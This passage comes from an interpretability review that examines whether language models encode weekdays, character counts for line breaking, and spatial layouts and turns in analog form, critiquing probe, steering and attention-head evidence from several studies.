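$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \right\rVert.$$

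Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. Wurgaft and colleagues call the curves approximately isometric, meaning that distances on one are nearly proportional to distances on the other.

However, they computed this correlation from the seven averages, so it doesn't measure the points in between. Seven days make only 21 pairs, seven each at one, two and three days apart. Any two closed curves that pass through the days in the same order at roughly equal intervals would have a correlation close to 1.

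Their steering experiments do use the points between the days. To go from Tuesday to Friday, for example, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve in turn. The probability moved smoothly from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. When they followed a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The straight line passes inside the ring. If the ring were a perfect circle with evenly spaced days, the line's midpoint would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are.

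Outputs along the curve also stayed closer to the model's ordinary outputs, with a total deviation of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for straight lines. Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would produce the smooth sequence of outputs. The path they found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did ($R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42).

So the curve is clearly the better route for steering. It is less clear that its in-between points mean anything. The model says "Wednesday" on the way from Tuesday to Friday partly because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve through the average for Wednesday. Only the stretches between the averages test continuity, and a gradual change there is easy to get. At the end, the model computes a score for each day and converts the scores into probabilities. If only Monday and Tuesday are in the running, with scores $s_M$ and $s_T$, the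 probability of Tuesday is

$$P(\text{Tuesday}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_T - s_M)}}.$$

Moving gradually from one activation to the other near the end of the network changes the scores, and therefore the probability, gradually. This would happen even if the model had an unrelated symbol for each day.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, also steered models to points between the averages for days. They found that steering along such curves was competitive with the best of the other methods they compared. But they scored whether the text was about the right concept and covered its full range, and these scores don't show what a point between two days represents.

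### Seven steps round the ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the curve in the same way but steered much earlier. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they changed the activation at the name of the day in layer 2, so the rest of the network could process the change. As they moved the activation round the curve at a steady speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. When they steered at layer 2, the steps became more pronounced from layer to layer.

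They also measured how sensitive the model is to small changes at each point. If $x$ is the activation at layer 2 and $y$ is the one at the full stop in layer 28, the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each number in $y$ changes with each number in $x$. Its overall size,

$$\lVert J \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2},$$

measures how much a small change matters, whatever its direction. Earlier studies had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, with sharp boundaries between them. If the whole ring consisted of normal activations, we would expect low sensitivity all the way round. Gupta and colleagues found seven minima instead, one at each day. The minima also extended towards the centre and out beyond the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

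They repeated the measurement in two other models. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Model | Overall | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 |

The spokes are a rather small effect in Llama and barely present in GPT-2 XL. The figures for movement along the ring are more relevant to continuity, because equal movements along a continuous scale should have roughly equal effects. These figures are large in the two newer models.

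The steps might come only from the words the model can output, since there are seven names for days and none for anything in between. To check, Gupta and colleagues prevented the model from choosing any day's name. The effect became much smaller, but all seven peaks between the days remained. The researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a normal activation, and that their results could depend on how they drew the curve between the averages. A real path from Monday to Tuesday might run through activations that the fitted curve misses.

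### Looking for something between the days

Their other experiments rely less on the fitted curve. If the positions between days are meaningful, some text should produce activations there, and text that mentions a time of day is an obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral, the activation for "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

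Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. They found the same tendency, but no hour moved the activation by more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring were a clock for the week with noon at the centre of each day, 11 p.m. would be about 24° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far as the hours did. Llama does distinguish the hours, but 99.8% of the variation among their average activations lies outside the plane of the ring.

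They also tested whether moving along the ring changes the time the model predicts. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average hour from the probabilities of the possible continuations. Moving the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). They then made a change of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones. This made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the test could detect a change in time. Together, these results are good evidence that the ring does not encode the time of day.

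A point between two days could also mean the model is unsure which day is right. Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favoured one day over the other, and recorded the activation at the full stop. When the sentence was more balanced, the activations stayed near one day's spoke but moved towards the centre, by 21% to 27% at an even split. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke.

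An average over all the sentences could easily fall between two days even if few individual activations did. The two groups overlapped too much to separate clearly for neighbouring days, so the evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart. This is unfortunate, because neighbouring days such as Monday and Tuesday are the more natural place to look for a continuous scale.

Finally, they searched ordinary web text for anything else that might fill the gaps, collecting 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens that ended in the name of a day. At first the gaps looked full, because the activations for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days in turn, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving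 seven separate clusters.

The earlier words in an excerpt therefore shift all seven days in roughly the same way and hardly rotate the ring. However, the later layers receive the activations without the average subtracted. The experiment shows that the days keep their relative positions, but it doesn't show that the model never produces an activation in the gaps between them.

### How both results could be right

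Gupta and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering at the name of the day in layer 2 still produced steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 still produced a smooth change, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The wording could have mattered, since having to name a day might be enough to produce steps. The seven days receive 74% of the probability when the model answers a question about days, compared with 2% at the full stop of the sentences about missed trains.

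The place of the intervention matters more. The activation at the name of the day represents the day in the question, while the activation at the last token comes to represent the answer. Steering at the name of the day no longer worked by layer 22, and steering at the last token did not work until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition. There are two rings, one for the question and one for the answer, and they need not have the same format.

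The number of layers left after a change probably matters too. After a change at layer 2, many layers can still shift an unusual activation towards the nearest day, whereas after layer 28 the model does little more than turn the activation into probabilities. Anderson's point about representation-process pairs applies here, because the same seven points on a curve can work as a list for layers that sort activations into days and as a graded quantity for a step that computes scores from them.

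### Does analog require continuity?

Suppose Gupta and colleagues are right about the early layers, and the model has seven separate states in a ring, with similar states for nearby days. This arrangement preserves the order of the days without a continuous scale. Whether it is analog depends on which side is right in an old philosophical disagreement.

Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that an analog system must be dense, with a third value always lying between any two. By this standard, a clock hand that sweeps smoothly is analog, unlike one that ticks. The ring of weekdays would not be analog either, however the model used it.

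The philosopher David Lewis objected in *Analog and Digital* that Goodman's account counts some analog representations as digital. If a machine represents larger numbers by higher voltages, it seems analog even if the voltage can only rise one volt at a time. Maley (2020) develops this view in *Analog Computation and Representation*, arguing that a representation is analog if one of its properties consistently increases or decreases with the quantity it represents, apart from differences too small to count. A ticking second hand is analog with a resolution of one second, and an hourglass is analog whether it holds sand or a liquid. Maley also describes components of real analog computers that made a voltage jump from one level to another. On this view, the ring of weekdays could be analog, like a clock hand that ticks once a day.

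A ring fits Maley's definition a little awkwardly, because a quantity that only increases can't come back to where it started. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) allow for such cases in *The Structure of Analog Representation*. They count hue in a photograph as analog, although no hue is greater than another. They decide whether a system is analog by the rule that connects a representation with what it represents. A map could show 100 population densities in 100 shades of red by the rule that darker means denser, or by a list that assigns each shade separately. Even if the list produced the same map, they would call only the first system analog. They also think that systems can be more or less analog. Three arrow lengths on trail signs can perfectly mirror the order of three ranges of distance, but there is little structure to mirror, and the same is presumably true of seven days.

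Lewis and Maley's answer, that an analog format need not be continuous, seems better, since it would be odd if replacing the liquid in an hourglass with sand changed the kind of representation. But it makes the experiments on continuity much less decisive. A ticking clock hand would also produce seven steps, so the steps don't show that the ring works as a list. If Lewis and Maley are right, the remaining question is whether later layers use the distances between days.

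There is little evidence that the distances between days affect Llama's answers. Llama could convert each day into a number with a table of seven entries, like the list of shades, without using those distances. The model tends to give some probability to neighbouring days, which could be an effect of distance or of its arithmetic. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two units that track whether a sum is odd or even, some of the probability in months problems moved to neighbouring months. Questions about how far apart two days are would be a better test, but Feucht and colleagues did not include them.

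The results are also weaker evidence about space than they may seem, because weekdays are discrete. No day lies between Monday and Tuesday, so representing one would be of little use to a model. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next, since colours vary continuously, and the same tests would make sense for places. The weekday results show that a smooth curve through a few averages can pass through points that don't correspond to anything the model represents, so researchers who fit such curves to cities or dates need to test the points in between. Quantities with many more values, such as the number of characters in a line, provide more points to test.

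## Counting characters to find the end of a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often break their lines at a fixed width, and a language model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. To do this well, it needs a count of the characters already on the line, but its input is a sequence of tokens that doesn't show how many characters each one contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They explain both how the model builds up the count and how later steps use it, so their account is more complete than any available for cities or weekdays.

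### Will the next word fit?

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly, whatever the width.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples limits each line to 50 characters. The first two lines are 49 and 47 characters long, and the third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum". In a second version, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin".

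| | tin | aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Line limit | 50 | 50 |
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with its space | 4 | 9 |
| Length with the word added | 46 | 51 |
| Correct prediction | the word | a line break |

The text doesn't state the limit either. The first two lines alone show only that it is between 49 and 52 characters, because the first line has 49 and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines. That doesn't affect this example, because even if the model used the previous line's 47 characters as the limit, "tin" would fit and "aluminum" would not.

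### Adding up token lengths

The starting vector of each token carries information about the token's length. The model turns these lengths into a count mainly through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which can attend to different earlier tokens.

For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends almost entirely to the last line break. It then shifts its attention to the most recent tokens. The amount of attention left on the line break indicates roughly how far into the line the current token is. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that attends to the line break for the first four tokens contributes an estimate of about 16 characters during that time, and a higher one afterwards. It also adjusts the estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

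Different heads shift their attention at different points. The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head's output varies along nearly a straight line, but the sum of these outputs follows a curve.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the whole activation after layer 1 (the second layer) predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. As with cities, coarse information could be enough for a similar score. If every count from 1 to 150 were equally common, a predictor given only which of ten 15-character bands the count was in would score 0.99.

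Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each of the 150 character counts and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within these dimensions, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve somewhat like a helix.

They also used a method related to the sparse autoencoders that had revealed the ring of weekdays, and found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, with some overlap between ranges. Two are active at the word "called" in the example, one that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and one that responds to counts of about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the counts get higher. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that each respond when the animal is in a particular place.

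They argue that a curve is a good compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. With a straight line, the model would need either very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Separate directions would need 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts fairly distinct without making any vector especially long.

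The compromise has a side effect called ringing. As two counts get farther apart, their vectors become less similar, then point in partly opposite directions, and then become somewhat more similar again. The counts are in the correct order along the curve, but the straight-line distance between two activations is a poor guide to the difference between counts that are far apart. So the curve is depictive only over short stretches, where the distance between activations still reflects the difference between counts.

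### Turning one curve against another

The activation at each line break represents the length of the line that has just ended, on a curve much like the one for the current count. To detect that the edge is near, the model has to compare a position on one curve with a position on the other. It does this with what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. A head's attention from the current token to an earlier line break depends on the score

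$$(W_Q h_{\text{now}}) \cdot (W_K h_{\text{break}})$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights. Before this multiplication, the directions that represent a count and an equal line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. After it, Gurnee and colleagues found similarities close to 1, and the best match for each count was now a slightly larger width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, there was almost no such pattern.

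A circle shows why this works. Put a count of $i$ at the angle $\alpha i$ and a width of $k$ at $\alpha k$, and let the head turn every count by a further $\alpha\varepsilon$. The score is then

$$\cos\big(\alpha(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, and is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. Suppose that one full turn covers 150 characters, so that $\alpha$ is 2.4°, and that $\varepsilon$ is 8. For a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 42 and 0.60 at a count of 20. For a width of 100, it is 1 at a count of 92. The same turn works for every width. The peak is rather broad, but a second circle that turns three times as fast would help, because its score at a count of 20 is −0.93. The additional dimensions of the model's curve allow sharper distinctions in a similar way.

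This comparison would not work if the model stored each quantity as a single number. The head would multiply the two numbers. For a count of 42, the product would be 2,100 with a width of 50 and 6,300 with a width of 150, even though the edge is much farther away in the second case.

A single boundary head also gives ambiguous results. One head, for example, has similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. The model therefore uses about three heads together, each with a different offset, and their summed output distinguishes counts across the whole range.

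The model still has to compare the remaining space with the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token along perpendicular directions. In the example, the two continuations are like the points (8, 4) and (8, 9) on a sheet of graph paper, and the straight line where the two numbers are equal separates them. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a flat boundary on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary would rank them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model has guessed the wrong next word.

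### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first erased the dimensions that contain it from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Erasing the same number of random dimensions had little effect.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for its true count and adding the average for another count $c$:

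$$h \rightarrow h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the count to decide where to break lines. But every $\mu_c$ is the average for a count that occurs in the data, so unlike the experiments on weekdays, these edits don't test points between the averages.

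### Two at-signs that spoil the count

Gurnee and colleagues also used what they learned to make the model miscount. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. "@@" acts as a delimiter there, so starting the count from it can make sense.

When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to the at-signs and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. The original probability of a line break was 0.79, and most pairs lowered it only moderately. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to lower the probability more.

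They call these errors visual illusions, after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, though they don't claim that the causes are the same. The errors also occurred when they asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. The model tended to judge the one containing "@@" shorter, unless the part after the at-signs was longer than the whole of the other text. We would expect this if the model measures from the at-signs.

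The illusions are useful evidence because Gurnee and colleagues predicted them from the mechanism and produced them by changing only the text. Any user could type the two at-signs, whereas editing an activation can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The illusions show that the count depends on where certain attention heads locate the start of the line. They don't show what format the count is stored in, because a model that looked up lengths in a table would also make errors if it started counting in the wrong place.

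### Open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer.

| Model | Breaks predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Best layer | Variation in three dimensions |
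|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 0.79 | 5 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

In most of these models, the averages for each character count formed a smooth, ordered curve. Sinii and Balagansky also found features in Llama and Gemma that respond to limited ranges of counts, with peaks spread over almost the whole line. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of the breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, so size alone does not explain which models succeed. The researchers suspect that the training text makes the difference.

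The main differences from Haiku were that the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers and that three dimensions captured most of the variation, where Haiku needed six. The models themselves may differ, but the results may also differ because Sinii and Balagansky used only one line width, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used many. The two Pythia models again show that a probe's score can be a poor guide to how well a model uses the count. The probe did slightly better on the smaller model, even though that model predicted far fewer of the line breaks.

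In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a helix at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 97% of the variation in three dimensions. Unlike Sinii and Balagansky, they intervened on the model. Removing these three dimensions made its line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations closer to a perfect helix, without telling the model where a line should break. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so a cleaner helix is not enough for better line breaks, and the training must also have changed something outside it. Nor is a cleaner helix necessary, since ordinary training on line breaks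 reduced the error further, to 4.6, although it hardly improved the helix.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has the closest match to Haiku's boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) began with prompts such as a request for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". They found three heads in layer 18 that respond at overlapping distances from the end of the sentence. The same heads are active near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. When the model reads several random strings of equal length, it stores their length at the mark that closes each string. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at these marks with ones from shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length.

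As in Haiku, the target length and the current position lie on two curves that show ringing, and attention heads line the curves up. Two of the three researchers also led the Haiku work, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it extends the finding to another company's model and to other tasks.

### Ten features or one curve?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the count in Haiku both as a position on a curve and as the activity of ten features. The features vary in strength, so the second description differs from a list of facts such as "the count is between 35 and 55". At the word "called", the true count is 42, but the two active features would put it between about 45 and 55 if both were plain facts. When the strength of each feature is included, mixtures of two or three neighbouring features reproduce the averages for all 150 counts quite closely, apart from slight kinks near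 the features.

So these are two descriptions of one mechanism, as Gurnee and colleagues think, provided that the features come in degrees. The activations and weights are the same under both descriptions, which makes this case simpler than Anderson's, where a different process has to make up for a different format.

The curve is usually the better description because it explains more with fewer parts. A boundary head can be described as a single rotation of one curve relative to another, whereas describing it with features takes a long table of how strongly each feature for the current count interacts with each feature for the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax", though they found the curve only by using the features to work out where to look. Their first attempts, with ordinary probes, failed partly because they tried to decode quantities that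 the model doesn't represent separately.

It is less clear whether the ten features are natural parts of the model or depend on the method used to find them. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes and got features with very similar ranges, although some features split into versions for different line widths. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, are more doubtful about such features in general. They found that sparse autoencoders split Llama-3.1-8B's curves for quantities such as years and temperatures among many partly redundant features. They point out that different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well, and that strengthening one feature alone can push an activation off the curve. If this is also true of character counts, the curve is a more basic description than the features.

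### Does the model treat the count as a magnitude?

The boundary heads are the best evidence so far that a language model computes with an analog representation. A boundary head's score depends on how far apart two positions are, and the same weights compare them for every line width, so the head uses the arrangement itself. In the weekday problems, by contrast, Llama could have used the ring just to identify the starting day.

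A defender of the list view could answer that a table can do the same. With 150 unrelated directions, one for each count, a matrix could match every count with the right width by replacing each direction with the one eight places further on. Gurnee and colleagues describe a mathematical construction that connects such a table to a rotation. They start with a circle of vectors in as many dimensions as there are values, where shifting each value to the next only reorders the coordinates. When they reduce the vectors to a few dimensions while preserving as much of their similarity as possible, the reordering becomes a rotation, and in this sense a boundary head's rotation resembles a compressed table.

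Compression to six dimensions, however, makes neighbouring counts share most of their representation, so the weights act on 42 and 43 in nearly the same way. In the full table, a designer could change the entry for 42 without affecting 43, and an error could turn 42 into any other number. After compression, errors tend to be small, and probes that choose among the 150 counts are typically off by about five characters. On Maley's account, the compressed representation qualifies as analog because position along the curve changes consistently with the count and later steps depend on that position.

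Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how Llama represents lengths given in words with how it represents the lengths of random strings and DNA sequences. For each length of one kind, they found the length of another kind with the most similar activation. The matching lengths were close to proportional ($r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97), which a list of labels would not explain well. The model may simply be recording all of these lengths in tokens, but even then it would be placing different kinds of length on one scale.

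The main weakness is that most of these curves are averages over many tokens. If the model sorted tokens into ten bands and sometimes put one in a neighbouring band, the averages could still change smoothly with the count. A researcher could test this by fitting the curve without counts from 41 to 49, then giving the model the curve's point for 45. If the model uses the curve as a scale, it should break lines as if 45 characters had gone by. If it sorts counts into bands, its predictions should stay almost the same for several characters at a time and then change abruptly as the point is moved in small steps from 40 to 50.

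## Object layouts and turns described in sentences

A sentence such as "The cup is to the left of the plate" states a spatial fact in propositional form. A model could store the fact in that form, or it could give the two objects positions in something like a map. The difference matters once there are several facts. If a second sentence puts a spoon behind the cup, a map also shows where the spoon is relative to the plate, but a model that stored only the two facts would have to deduce it.

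### Six words for six directions

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences that placed one household object above, below, to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence identified the relation almost perfectly. But each sentence contains the word for the relation, so a program that searched for that word would do just as well.

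Their main evidence is geometric. In a space with three axes, the direction for "below" should be the reverse of the one for "above", and the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" should be the sum of those for "above" and "right". At layer 24, "left" was 15° from the reverse of "right", but "above" was 63° from the reverse of "below", and "in front" was 84° from the reverse of "behind". When Tehenan and colleagues kept only the three dimensions in which the directions varied most, these angles fell to 5°, 12° and 6°. For the four diagonals that combine above or below with left or right, the average angle between the sum and the actual direction also fell, from 67° to 6°.

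Reducing the dimensions can produce much of this geometry by itself. Suppose the model had six unrelated symbols, each at right angles to all the others. One possible axis is

$$v_1 = \frac{\text{above} - \text{below}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

with similar axes for the other two pairs. On $v_1$, "above" lies at 0.71, "below" at −0.71 and the other four symbols at 0. Six unrelated symbols therefore form a perfect three-dimensional compass, and the method would choose these axes if opposites were just slightly less alike than other pairs. So it is informative that the right words end up opposite each other, but the small angles add little. The three axes would capture only 60% of the variation among six unrelated symbols, though, and Tehenan and colleagues report that three dimensions capture nearly all of the variation among their probes' directions. That counts in favour of real structure if it holds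 for all six relations. With only four, three dimensions are always enough.

Another reason the sums are weak evidence is that the phrase "above and to the right" contains both "above" and "right", so an activation that only recorded which words had occurred would also be close to the sum.

Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model by adding the direction for a relation just before the answer and asking where the object was. The model named the added relation every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did worst. The larger problem is that adding the "left" direction right before the answer may only make the word "left" more likely. In Othello-GPT, changing one disc in the model's internal board changed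 which moves it predicted as legal on other squares. A comparable test here would change the cup's position and then ask about the spoon.

They deliberately left out distances, so the relations have no magnitude to represent. Sentences that put the cup 10, 20 or 30 cm to the left would allow a better test, because in an analog format the activation should move farther in the "left" direction as the distance grows.

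### Positions that no sentence states

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used problems that require the model to combine several sentences. In one problem, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, but the sentences appear in a different order. The model must work out where E is relative to A. The steps left and right cancel, so E is directly behind A.

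For the position of the last object relative to the first, the best linear probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 in Llama 3 8B. In a second task, the models followed instructions to move, reflect or rotate a point, and probes for its final coordinates reached about 0.40. In a third, the models had to work out which way someone was facing after a series of turns, and there the probes scored about 0. (These figures are for English and for the versions trained to follow instructions.)

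The recipe for the first task makes it possible to estimate a floor. Each sentence puts a new object one step away from a randomly chosen earlier one, and a problem has between 3 and 10 such sentences. Only the steps on the path from the first object to the last affect the answer. A program that ignored the names and added up every step in the text would include the other steps as noise. If all lengths and directions are equally common, its score would be

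$$R^2 = \frac{\text{average number of steps on the path}}{\text{average number of steps in the text}} \approx \frac{2.8}{6.5} \approx 0.42.$$

So the probes may have found little more than a running count of words such as "left" and "behind". Counting would also explain the score of 0 for headings. Someone who turns right ends up facing east if they started facing north, but west if they started facing south. Because the effect of a turn depends on the starting direction, no weighted sum of the starting direction and the number of turns can predict the final heading well.

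The models' answers were not much better. With four options to choose from, Qwen2.5-7B got 49% of the layout problems, 62% of the coordinate problems and 28% of the turning problems right. Llama 3 got 4%, 2% and 2%, even though its probes scored about as well as Qwen's. Guessing would get about 25%, so Llama 3 probably failed to answer with a letter at all.

Interventions gave some evidence that the models use what they encode. An and colleagues replaced activations in the coordinate task with activations from a version with one different move. The output shifted towards that version's answer, most strongly for replacements in layers 14 to 18. This shows that the middle layers carry information about the moves, but not necessarily as a position, because the replacement also includes everything else that differs between the two versions.

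An and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that matter for each task. Only 12–18% of these features were shared between tasks, whereas a single map serving all three tasks should probably produce more overlap. They describe the encoding as "conditional and partial", which seems fair but may overstate the encoding, given the floor for the layout task.

### Turning round in a described room

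Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, studied turning in more detail. In one example, the model reads that it is standing in a room and sees a plate. It turns left by 90° and sees a faucet, right by 180° and sees a wardrobe, and left by 360° and sees the wardrobe again. It then turns left by 90° and must name what it now sees, which is the plate. If the last turn leads to a view the text has not described, the correct answer is "unknown".

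Each problem has two to five turns, each of 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360°. People made no mistakes. The models, some of which were also trained on images, mostly did much worse, as the table shows. Its last row gives the score of a simple rule that ignores headings: repeat the last object after a turn of 0° or 360°, and otherwise answer "unknown".

| | Two turns | Five turns | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
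| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78% | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 70% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 93% | 77% | 86% |
| Simple rule (calculated) | 88% | 65% | 75% |

If the five angles are equally common, the last turn changes nothing in 40% of problems, and the rule is then right. It is also right whenever the last turn leads to a new view. For a problem with $n$ turns, its accuracy is

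$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8^{\,n-1},$$

because each turn reduces the expected number of views still unseen by a fifth. None of the models that answered immediately did clearly better than this rule overall. Their accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they keep track of which way they are facing. Qwen3-VL-32B evidently does keep track when it can write out its reasoning first.

Yang, Jian and colleagues probed the activations at the end of each instruction. In most layers, the probes identified the direction and angle of the turn more than 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because the instruction states both. The probes were much less accurate for the resulting heading. In the models trained on images, this accuracy rose up to about layer 20 of 28 and then fell.

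The kind of probe may explain part of the difficulty. Turning right by 90° and turning left by 270° lead to the same heading, as do left by 90° and right by 270°. A linear probe that reads direction and angle separately can't sort these four turns by heading, just as linear probes on Othello-GPT couldn't tell black discs from white ones. Nonlinear probes did better, but they may have combined direction and angle themselves.

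To find out where the process fails, the researchers compared pairs of problems that differed only in the direction of the last turn. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one problem to the other and measured the effect on the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only a few heads had a large effect, nearly all of them after layer 20. One attends to every possible answer, and two others attend mainly to the answer the model goes on to give. Another attends to the word "unknown". When the researchers disabled that head, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 66% to 41%. By the calculation above, the correct share is about 35%.

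Yang, Jian and colleagues conclude that the model computes its heading in the middle layers but then fails to connect it with the object seen there. This is plausible, but the model may also represent the heading poorly. Retraining only the 32 most important heads raised accuracy from 49% to 79%. This is only weak evidence that the heading was already available to those heads, because the simple rule reaches 75% without it. Retraining the whole model raised accuracy to 96%.

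Because every turn is a multiple of 90°, a model could score perfectly without an analog format, using only four labels and a table of which label follows which.

### A rotation that may not represent turning

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes something inside Llama-3.1-8B that looks more like mental rotation. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, with a plant on Alice's left. The model has to answer whether the plant is on the left or the right from Alice's or Bob's point of view. For each version of the question, the researchers subtracted the average activation for objects on Alice's right from the average for objects on her left. This gave two left-right directions at every layer, one for questions about Alice's view and one for Bob's.

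The two directions were similar in early layers but diverged in later ones, where their cosine similarity fell by 1.40 (a complete reversal would be a fall of 2). If they started parallel, they ended about 114° apart. One could compare this with a person imagining walking round the table to Bob's chair.

However, the model's representations also rotate when it has to lie, a task that involves no turning in space. The direction that separates true statements from false ones turns away from the corresponding direction when the model is honest, with an average fall of 1.45. Yang, Chan and colleagues suggest that rotation may be a general way of transforming a representation to suit the task.

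There is also a simpler explanation, in which nothing rotates. Suppose that the activation contains the side stated in the text, with strength $s$, and the answer, with strength $a$, along two directions at right angles. For Alice's view, the stated side and the answer agree. For Bob's, the answer is reversed, so the two left-right directions are $(s, a)$ and $(s, -a)$. Their cosine similarity is

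$$\frac{s^2 - a^2}{s^2 + a^2}.$$

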